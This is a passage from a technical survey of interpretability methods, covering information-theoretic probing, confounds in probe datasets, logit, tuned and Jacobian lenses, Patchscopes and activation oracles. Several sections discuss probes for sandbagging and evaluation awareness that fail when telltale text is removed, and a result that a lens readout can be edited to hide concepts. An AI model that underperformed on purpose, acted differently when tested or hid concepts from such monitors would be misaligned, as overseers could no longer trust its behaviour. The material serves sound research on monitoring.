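Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raise a more basic objection. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much a hidden state $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the hidden state, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains afterwards. A model computes its hidden states from the text $S$ and nothing else that varies between examples. A theorem called the data-processing inequality says that computation cannot add information about a label, so

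$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

If no two texts produce the same hidden states, someone with unlimited computing power could recover a text from its hidden states, so the hidden states contain as much information as the text. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption mild, because two long lists of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly.

On this definition, the words "the company that created Visual Basic" contain as much information about Microsoft as any hidden state does, and so do the hidden states of an untrained model. Training a model would not change how much information it holds about the company, and searching for the layer where "Microsoft" appears would be pointless.

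Pimentel and colleagues therefore call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. They recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because any probe's average loss gives a lower limit on the mutual information between the representation and the property, and a better probe brings that limit closer to the true value. They also object to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. The ideal solver of such a task is a lookup table, so selecting for high selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

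But their own experiments reveal a problem with the definition. They compared hidden states from a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer from Google, with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. In theory, the hidden states must contain at least as much information as the vectors, because the word can be recovered from them. Yet on part-of-speech tagging, the hidden states scored higher in only five of eleven languages. In the others, the estimated gain was negative, which is impossible for the true gain. The probes, trained on limited data, had failed to extract all the information in the hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a model may make information easier to extract, and urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

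Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. They give the example of an intercepted message in code. In the ordinary sense it contains full information about the enemy's plans, but it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Their measure therefore depends on $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction methods that the reader is able to use:

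$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](T)\right]$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest average loss that any method in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach given the hidden state, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest it can reach without it. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible function, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If it includes only linear probes, the formula measures how much the hidden state can lower a linear probe's average loss. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can grow through computation, just as decryption makes a message more useful. A linear probe might be able to read only the name "Visual Basic" from an early layer but also "Microsoft" from a later one, so under this measure it makes sense to search for the layer where "Microsoft"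 becomes readable.

In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defend the original dichotomy by splitting a probe's average loss into parts:

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}$$

The last term measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. They reason that a low loss can come either from high mutual information or from a small last term, meaning that the probe has learned the task. But the last term can never be negative, so the loss cannot drop below $H(T) - I(T;R)$. Training can therefore help a probe extract information that is hard to decode, but it cannot produce a low loss on hidden states that lack the information.

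Zhu and Rudzicz also show that Hewitt and Liang's criterion and the one Pimentel and colleagues use have nearly the same sources of error in theory, and report that the two "highly agree" in practice. However, across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlations between the criteria were only 0.09 to 0.16 in the three languages tested. They consider this agreement high because switching between accuracy and loss within one criterion gave correlations just as weak.

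Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right. The text always contains the information, and the score measures how well a particular type of probe can extract it. A linear probe is a reasonable stand-in for the model's own layers, but only an intervention can show that those layers use the information.

### When the label and the format coincide

None of this helps if a probe can predict the labels from an incidental feature of the dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. Researchers often claim that models represent different types of reasoning differently, and test this with a separate benchmark for each type. Sahoo and colleagues ran this kind of test on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, using 250 questions each from LogiQA 2.0 (deduction), ARC-Challenge (induction) and αNLI (abduction, or choosing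 the best explanation).

At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source benchmark necessarily reached 100% too, because each benchmark had exactly one label. The first probe could be detecting deduction or the style of the LogiQA benchmark, and no score on this dataset could show which.

To remove the effect of format, Sahoo and colleagues predicted each hidden state from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance. They conclude that format accounted for all of the original separation.

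The conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Because the source and the label are identical, subtracting the effect of the source removes almost any difference between the average hidden states of the three groups, whatever caused it. A model with a perfect internal marker for deduction would probably have failed the same test. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal, and they leave a milder version, which subtracts only the number of options and the response length, to later work. When they tested the two benchmarks that both have four options, the probe remained nearly perfect, so the number of options alone cannot explain the result. The study does establish that the usual design provides no evidence either way.

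A better dataset varies the format separately from the property being probed. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Most probes for this are trained to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chats, so a probe could succeed by detecting multiple-choice layout. The new design has four groups, with tests and ordinary requests each appearing in both rigid benchmark format and casual format. To fill the hardest group, the researchers had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite real user requests as benchmark questions.

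*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that standard probes mostly track format, but that training on pairs in which format and context vary independently recovers a real signal of context. A confound in the dataset is therefore a reason to distrust a probe's score, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the property.

### When the text announces the answer

A probe for hidden behaviour may only be detecting text that describes the behaviour. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on a test, may have a system prompt that tells it to do so, or may write out its plan before answering. Its hidden states will then reflect those words. Anyone who reads the transcript could also find them, so a probe that depends on them adds little.

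*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes after filtering out such text in three settings: sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests, so the sandbagging probe did little better than chance. The missing text may not account for the whole drop, because the specially trained models may also differ from the originals in ways that make the probes less accurate. But a safety team would most want a probe for sandbagging that the model never mentions, since a text monitor can't detect it.

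A probe can score highly by responding to single words. *The Illusion of Intent* examines probes that detect malicious requests and often score almost perfectly, even on datasets they weren't trained on. After the researchers removed the most predictive words, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the probes were still picking up some information about the requests. They were probably responding to remaining words that were more common in the harmless requests.

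Before removing anything, researchers can check whether surface features explain a probe's score by training a classifier on the text alone, without the language model. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a classifier that uses counts of three- to five-character sequences. If the text classifier scores as well as the probe, surface features are enough to explain the probe's score. If it scores much worse, the property is easier to extract from the hidden states than from the raw text, which is the advantage that usable information is meant to capture. However, a stronger text classifier might close the gap.

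### One concept, thirty-six prompts

Even when the dataset is sound, researchers have to choose the prompts that define the concept. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much this choice matters for evaluation awareness. The usual method is a difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs and wrapped them around identical task text. The score for each pair was the largest gap between the direction's AUROC and 0.5 at any layer:

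$$\max_\ell \left|\mathrm{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5\right|$$

Researchers have used such scores to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Two earlier studies, by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek, found opposite trends. Noël found that changing the wording could produce either trend in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

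With only four models, extreme correlations are easy to get by chance, and Noël acknowledges that the change of sign alone would prove little. But when Noël split the test items in half, each pair of framings gave a similar trend in both halves, so the trend was a stable effect of the wording. Two directions built from the same framings but different items were also almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction), while two built from different framings had a similarity of only 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores.

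This agrees with what Natarajan and colleagues found for deception probes, where the wording of two instructions explained most of the variation in performance. Collecting more test items does not help much, because the error comes from the prompts. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine pairs of framings, assuming the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

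The test items had a giveaway as well. Those labelled as tests were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and those labelled as ordinary use were real user requests. A classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Almost any direction related to format would therefore get a good score. To find out how good, Noël took the paired hidden states behind Manek's directions, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and flipped the sign of each difference at random:

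$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1, +1\}$$

The random signs make the direction meaningless but leave the rest of the method unchanged, including the choice of the best layer. These meaningless directions scored 70% to 116% of the published values. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the random-sign directions averaged 0.203 or 0.220, depending on how Noël formatted the prompts.

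Noël concludes that this way of measuring whether models recognise tests is unreliable, not that models fail to recognise them. The trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported held after correcting for the choice of the best layer, which reduced its correlation only from 0.600 to 0.561. However, Noël could not run the random-sign test on their models.

Carefully matching prompts solves part of the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction built from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and tested on separate datasets. The matching makes the direction less likely to reflect topic or length. It doesn't remove the dependence on wording, because Noël's framings produced different directions even though they surrounded identical task text.

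### Which control rules out what

A probe can pass every test in this table and still detect information that the model never uses.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels across all examples | The score is luck or an error in the evaluation | Memorised words; giveaways in the data |
| Give each word or position its own random label | The probe memorised a label for each word or position | Other shortcuts; giveaways in the data |
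| Probe an untrained model | Random mixing of the input words is enough for the score | Giveaways that a trained model makes easier to read |
| Measure description length | The probe needed many examples or a complex rule | Giveaways that are simple to learn |
| Train a classifier on the text alone | Simple surface features are enough for the score | Cues that the text classifier is too weak to find |
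| Vary format and label independently | The probe detects the format | Other differences between the groups |
| Remove telltale text | The probe reads an open statement of the answer | Subtler cues in the remaining text |
| Repeat with many prompt wordings | The result depends on one choice of words | Giveaways in the test items |
| Score directions with random signs | A meaningless direction would do as well | Real differences other than the intended one |

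## Transfer without training: lenses and Patchscopes

A probe can detect only the properties it was trained to detect. To find "Microsoft" in a hidden state, researchers have to suspect in advance that a company is there and collect labelled examples. Activation transfer avoids this by using a language model's existing ability to turn vectors into words. The simplest version, a lens, sends the hidden state straight to the output layer. Patchscopes, a more general method, inserts it into a model's processing of another prompt. Neither needs labelled examples, although some versions fit a map between layers or between models.

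### Skipping the remaining layers

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer, as if that layer were the last:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and "norm" is the model's final rescaling step, which shorter versions of the formula leave out. The output is a ranked list of tokens. At the last layer, this list is the model's actual prediction, but at earlier layers it can include words the model never writes.

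The logit lens works fairly well in late layers because each layer adds to the residual stream, so much of a late layer's vector is still present at the output. But *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the lens relies on a concept already lying along the direction it will have at the output. If "Microsoft" has one direction in layer 10 and another in layer 30, the lens may rank unrelated tokens first. The paper cites evidence that the lens is unreliable in early layers, favours some tokens over others, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

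That evidence comes from Belrose and colleagues, who proposed the tuned lens in 2023. It adds a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Training adjusts the correction to bring the lens's probabilities close to the model's final ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) gives the objective as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{\text{lens}})$, which measures the gap between the two. The model's own predictions are the target, so training requires no labelled data.

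This objective rewards a good guess at the final answer, whether or not the layer has computed it yet. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with a two-hop prompt whose answer is "red" and whose unstated step is "Mars". They number layers by percentage of the model's depth, from 0 to 100. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 on. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

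In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens hardly uses the hidden state. Its matrix there is almost the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens comes from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text.

### Following a small change to the output

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the causal question of how a slight change in a hidden state would affect the model's present and later outputs.

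Suppose we add a small vector $\delta$ to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position. Attention carries it to later positions too. For a small enough $\delta$, the shift at any position $t' \ge t$ is

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx G_{t,t'}\,\delta, \qquad G_{t,t'} = \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

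The matrix of derivatives, $G_{t,t'}$, is the Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the hidden state. The matrix differs between prompts and between pairs of positions, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over all of them, usually with 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\ t \le t'}{\mathrm{mean}}\; G_{t,t'}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

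Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The second formula is an approximation, because it multiplies the entire hidden state by derivatives, which describe the effects of small changes. Its output therefore roughly describes what the state tends to make the model say, but predicts the next token poorly.

The lens gives each token $w$ its own direction. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the score as an inner product, which without the rescaling is

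$$\text{score}(w) = v_w \cdot h_\ell, \qquad v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$$

where $u_w$ is the token's row in $W_U$. This has the same form as a linear probe for each word in the vocabulary, except that the weights come from the model's derivatives.

Averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept's general effect with its use in that prompt. Strengthening "spider" might mainly raise the score of "8" in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", but raise "web" in a story about a garden. Averaging over many texts largely cancels these prompt-specific effects, leaving the general tendency to produce the word "spider". There is also a mathematical reason to average. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) notes that the average of many gradients is the gradient of the average, so $v_w$ is the direction in which a small step raises a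 token's average score fastest.

Later outputs matter too. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). After reading "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves the fact that he played basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens based only on the next token may miss this. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a version of the Jacobian lens limited to the current position's output was only slightly better than the logit lens. Similarly, "Microsoft" is unlikely to be the next word after "Visual Basic" but likely to appear a sentence later.

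### Why a fitted map skips ahead

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both replace the remaining layers with a linear map, but they produce different words. Nanda explains that a fitted map, like the tuned lens, captures whatever tends to be in the final layer when a concept is present earlier, including conclusions that later layers have not yet reached. The Jacobian lens is based on the effect of a tiny change to the hidden state, which is too small to trigger those further computations.

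To illustrate the difference, suppose a hidden state holds "spider" with strength $s$, which is 1 in texts about spiders and 0 in others. Later layers pass $s$ on as the score for "spider" and add 3 to the score for "eight" whenever $s$ is above 0.5.

| At $s = 1$ | "spider" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual final scores | 1 | 3 |
| Straight line fitted to both kinds of text | 1 | 3 |
| Slope multiplied by $s$ | 1 | 0 |

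The fitted line ranks "eight" first, much as the tuned lens did with "red". But moving $s$ from 1 to 1.01 crosses no threshold, so the slope for "eight" is zero and the Jacobian method ranks "spider" first. Real layers respond more smoothly, and the separation is less clean.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets included two-hop facts, arithmetic and rhymes. A step counted as found if it was among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and the final score combined many values of $k$. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, but its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-hop facts. The tuned lens did worst, finding almost nothing on two sets where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. When the researchers instead measured how well each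 lens predicted the model's next token, the tuned lens came first and the Jacobian lens last.

In some cases the Jacobian lens shows the order of a calculation. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". At the last token, the intermediate value 21 reached the top of the lens's list first. The next intermediate value, 42, followed about eight layers later on the 100-point scale, and the answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers.

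In an outside replication, Nanda and two collaborators built the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They reproduced the findings for multilingual prompts and typos, but not those for poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thinks the failures could be due to experimenter error or a weaker model.

Building the lens takes fairly little compute. Each prompt requires one backward pass (which computes derivatives) per dimension of the hidden state. Nanda's team used 25 prompts, and Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were enough for the lens to beat the other two. On a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, four prompts took the team about an hour on eight high-end GPUs.

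### The J-space

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its hidden states have dimensions, so a combination of enough token directions could reproduce any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that need only a few:

$$\text{J-space} = \Big\{\sum_w c_w v_w \;:\; c_w \ge 0,\ \text{at most } k \text{ of the } c_w \text{ are non-zero}\Big\}$$

They usually set $k$ to 25 or less, because about 25 directions were active above chance at a typical position in the middle layers. The J-space part of a hidden state is the nearest point in this set. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in hidden states, so the lens leaves most of their content undescribed. Much of the rest seems to be low-level information about syntax and bookkeeping. Interventions suggest that the J-space part, though small, has an outsized effect on the model's reports.

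Twenty-five active directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because several can reflect the same one. When Claude had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens also ranked "whale", "fish" and "ocean" highly. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any one point. A high rank for "Microsoft" after "Visual Basic" could therefore mean that the model had identified the company, or only that the hidden state was related to software firms.

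### What the Jacobian lens misses

The lens can only name concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot" at best, and "blackmail" as "black", which a researcher could easily overlook. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the end of these passages and computed

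$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average for the word, $\mu$ is the overall average, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. This is essentially the difference of means with the covariance correction that Marks and Tegmark used for truth probes. The template lens is thus a set of probes for what the model is about to say, with labels that come from the way Claude wrote the passages.

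On 126 prompts whose unstated step was one to four tokens long, the Jacobian lens found far fewer of the longer words, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens sometimes gave the final answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. Either these layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian is too crude to find what they hold. This noise matters for two-hop questions because Biran, Gottesman and colleagues found that models resolve the bridge entity in early layers. In the last few layers, the readout switches to the next token. Even in the layers between, the output is an unstructured list of words. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear without showing how the model relates them.

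Researchers who use a lens to detect a particular concept also have to guess which words would reveal it, which is part of the problem lenses were meant to avoid. To detect evaluation awareness with the lens, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds up the probabilities of words on a chosen list and compares several such lists.

A single average Jacobian may also be too coarse. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant that sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster and combines the eight with learned weights.

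Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, identify a more fundamental weakness. Hidden states from real text fill only a small part of the available space, but the Jacobian also measures how the model would respond to changes that lead outside this part. The model's behaviour on real text does not constrain those responses. Mackey and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, someone could change the lens's readout at will without changing the model's outputs. They then trained a small add-on that erased concepts from the readout in this way. Limiting the lens to directions in which real hidden states vary would prevent this, but it made the readings much worse. A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, especially if the model's developer had a reason to hide it.

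### Patchscopes

A lens throws away the layers between the hidden state and the output. Patchscopes, the framework from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, can keep those layers and run them on a different prompt. A researcher chooses a source state (a text, a position, a model and a layer) and five settings for the target:

- a prompt $T$;
- a position $i^*$ in that prompt;
- a map $f$, which can leave the vector unchanged;
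- a model $\mathcal{M}^*$, which can be the same model;
- a layer $\ell^*$.

Suppose we want to know whether a hidden state from a news story about France is enough to recover the country's capital. We run the model on the story and save the state above "France" at some layer. Then we run the model on "The capital of X is" and, at layer $\ell^*$, replace the state above "X" with the saved one. The remaining layers run as usual. If the model continues with "Paris", it can recover the capital from the saved state without the story in its prompt. Unlike a probe, this method needs no list of possible capitals.

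To find out which token a state points to, Ghandeharioun and colleagues use a prompt of repeated words, such as "cat → cat; seven → seven; ?". The examples encourage the model to copy whatever comes last. They then replace the question mark's state with the saved one and use the model's next token as an estimate of the token it points to. They insert the state at the same layer it came from, so processing continues from the same depth.

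The researchers tested this prompt on four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters and checked how often the top token matched the model's actual prediction for the source text. From layer 10 upwards, the prompt beat both the logit lens and a tuned lens on all four models, by up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Every method did badly in the first ten layers.

There are two reasons to read this result narrowly. The tuned lens used here was a least-squares fit to the final hidden state, whereas the original is trained to match the model's output probabilities and might have done better. The test also measures how well a method predicts the final output. The Jacobian lens is worse at this than the tuned lens but better at finding unstated steps, so success on this test doesn't show that the repetition prompt would find "Microsoft" in a two-hop question.

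### Older methods as settings of one recipe

If the target layer is the last one, no attention layers remain to mix in information from other tokens, so the target prompt has no effect. The lenses are all transfers of this kind and differ only in the map $f$.

| Method | Map $f$ | Target layer | Target prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Last | Irrelevant |
| Tuned lens | Fitted matrix and constant | Last | Irrelevant |
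| Jacobian lens | Averaged Jacobian | Last | Irrelevant |
| Future Lens | Linear | Same as source | A fixed phrase or trained vectors |
| Token identity | None | Same as source | Examples of repetition |
| Attribute extraction | None | Every layer in turn | "The capital of X is" |
| Entity description | None | Same as source | Names with short descriptions, then "x" |

Future Lens (Pal et al., 2023) uses a single hidden state to try to recover several of the tokens that a model will write next. One of its target prompts is "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) also fits the recipe. It puts the hidden state into a placeholder in a request to repeat or summarise a message, and the same model answers in free text.

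### Twelve tasks against a probe

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared Patchscopes with linear probes on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Each example was a fact with a subject and an answer, such as a company and its chief executive. For Patchscopes, they took the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name in passages from Wikipedia and tried to recover the answer with a prompt for that type of fact. They also trained a logistic probe at each layer to pick the answer from those in its training data. The table gives accuracy averaged over source layers.

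| Task | Probe | Patchscope | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food from a country | 5.1% | 63.8% | Patchscope |
| Company CEO | 5.0% | 47.8% | Patchscope |
| Task done by a tool | 10.1% | 48.1% | Patchscope |
| Outside colour of a fruit | 35.5% | 71.0% | Patchscope |
| Country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% | Patchscope |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8% | 91.9% | Patchscope |
| Product's company | 58.9% | 63.2% | Neither |
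| Star's constellation | 17.5% | 18.4% | Neither |
| Inside colour of a fruit | 37.4% | 38.0% | Neither |
| Athlete's position | 75.9% | 72.2% | Neither |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8% | 46.3% | Neither |
| Category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% | Probe |

The scoring favoured Patchscopes. The researchers tried every target layer for each state and counted a success if the answer appeared in the first 20 generated tokens for any of those layers, while the probe had only one guess per state. The significance tests also treated a model's layers as separate measurements, although neighbouring layers hold similar states, so the p-values below 0.00001 probably overstate the certainty.

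The probes also had little training data. The twelve tasks had 1,453 examples in total, and six had fewer than 40 each. A probe that chooses among the answers in its training data can't name a chief executive missing from that data, which probably explains much of its low score of 5.0% on that task. In additional results, the probe scored zero on capital cities, where almost every country has a different answer, while the Patchscope scored 61.6%. The probe did much better when there were only a few possible answers, as for the phase of a substance. The comparison shows the practical advantage of an open vocabulary, but it is weak evidence of how much information the hidden states contain.

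Success is even weaker evidence of where the answer came from. Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only examples that GPT-J could answer when a normal prompt named the subject. A hidden state that held only the company's name might therefore have been enough, because the layers after the transfer could look up the chief executive. The researchers accept that success doesn't mean a state explicitly encodes the attribute.

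Patchscopes consistently beat the probe in early layers. Nearly all the cases where it did worse came from late source layers. The researchers suggest that the state in these layers has shifted towards predicting the next token and the attribute is harder to extract.

### Watching a name come together

Patchscopes can give readable output from early layers, where lenses fail. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran Vicuna 13B on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and took the hidden state at the last token of the name from successive layers. The target prompt listed three names, including Syria and Leonardo DiCaprio, each with a short description, and ended with "x". The model then wrote a description for each transferred state.

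| Source layer | Description that the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title of female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | A title of the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles |

At first the state seems to represent only "Wales". Over the next layers, attention brings in the earlier words, and the description changes from the country to the title and then to the person. A probe could not easily have shown this, because a researcher would have had to include "a title of queens consort" among its labels. The sequence of descriptions also varies between models. For "Will Smith", the descriptions from Vicuna 13B changed from the Smithsonian museum to a rock band and then to the actor, while those from Pythia 12B began with the gun maker Smith & Wesson.

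The descriptions don't establish exactly when the model identified Diana, since the reader may have supplied details such as her humanitarian work. The failures at layers 4 and 5 are more informative because the reader presumably had the same information about Diana in those runs. The states at those layers probably didn't yet contain enough of the name to identify her.

The researchers repeated the test with 400 names, half very well known and half obscure, and measured how closely the descriptions matched those on Wikipedia. The match improved over the first five layers and then slowly declined. It was much weaker for the obscure names.

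The method may cause the decline. A transfer at layer 7 leaves the original "x" in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. With "Paris Hilton", Vicuna's descriptions went from rigatoni to Hilton Hotels to the socialite by layer 6, but from layer 7 they began to describe "x" itself as a placeholder or a variable. A researcher who looked only at the later layers might wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented her.

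### Reading one model with another

One model can be used to interpret another model's hidden states. A larger model might describe a state better than the small model that produced it, but the two represent information in different coordinates, so the transfer needs a map between them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted a matrix and a constant for each pair of layers, as in their version of the tuned lens, to transfer states between two sizes of Vicuna and between two sizes of Pythia.

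With the repetition prompt, the larger model's top token matched the smaller model's prediction up to about 70% of the time for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia. Inserting the state into an early layer of the larger model generally worked best. Vicuna 13B generally produced better descriptions of people and places from Vicuna 7B's states than Vicuna 7B itself did. Pythia showed no such benefit, because its smaller version already produced better descriptions than the larger one. All these transfers were within a single model family, and the researchers left transfers between families to future work.

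A stronger reader model can also add more information from its own weights. Given one of Vicuna 7B's hidden states, Vicuna 13B might output the name of a company's chief executive even if the smaller model's weights never encoded it.

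## Trained readers: activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

The reader model in Patchscopes was not trained on transferred hidden states. Barez and colleagues warn that the transfer can push the reader's hidden states outside their usual range, which distorts or loses some of the information. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) got only nonsense when they replaced a word's input vector with a hidden state from a later layer and asked a copy of the model that had no extra training to describe that state.

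Extra training can help a reader interpret these vectors, but nobody can look up what a hidden state contains, so it isn't obvious what the reader should be trained to output.

### Planting the answer in a prompt

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, got around this by choosing the content in advance. In one of their examples, a user tells the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply, and an ordinary message follows. The hidden states should then carry the instruction. A language model writes a matching question and answer, such as how the assistant engages the user (by presenting paradoxes about quantum mechanics). Fine-tuning adjusts the reader's parameters $\phi$ to make the answer $a$ more probable, given the states $H$ and the question $q$:

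$$\min_\phi \; -\sum_{(H,q,a)} \log p_\phi(a \mid H, q)$$

If the reader always received the states above the instruction, it could learn just to copy the instruction. Some examples therefore include only the states above the later message, so the reader has to use whatever information attention carried forward from the instruction.

All 16,732 examples in the dataset were built this way. Barez and colleagues point out that a reader trained on data with too little variety may memorise superficial links between vectors and answers.

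### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) kept this approach but used far more varied training data. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about hidden states. The researchers built oracles for three open models and Claude Haiku 3.5 by training copies of those models. For the open models, they kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter.

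The oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer that the states come from, then one placeholder token per state, then a question. With three states from the Visual Basic prompt, it might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Which company does this text refer to?" As the oracle processes the prompt, the researchers add each state $v_i$ to the oracle's own state $h_i$ at the matching placeholder, just after the second layer:

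$$h'_i = h_i + \|h_i\| \cdot \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of $v_i$ but sets its length to 1, and multiplying by $\|h_i\|$ then gives it the same length as the placeholder's state. For example, if $h_i$ is (3, 4), with length 5, and $v_i$ is (0, 20), the formula adds (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9). A $v_i$ ten times as long would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of a hidden state but not its length. This also lets it accept vectors of any length, including the difference between two states.

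Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's state instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that, the placeholder states grew out of control during training, by a factor of 20 when they injected after the first layer and 100,000 when they injected after the second. The choice of layer mattered less. For Llama 3.3 70B, injecting after the first layer lowered test scores by 1% to 11%, but for the two smaller open models the training loss was about the same either way.

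The million training examples come from three sources:

| Task | Examples | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the text before or after the given states | 600,000 | The text itself |
| Answer a yes/no question about the text | 336,000 | Seven labelled datasets |
| Answer a question about the assistant's instructions | 64,000 | The LatentQA data |

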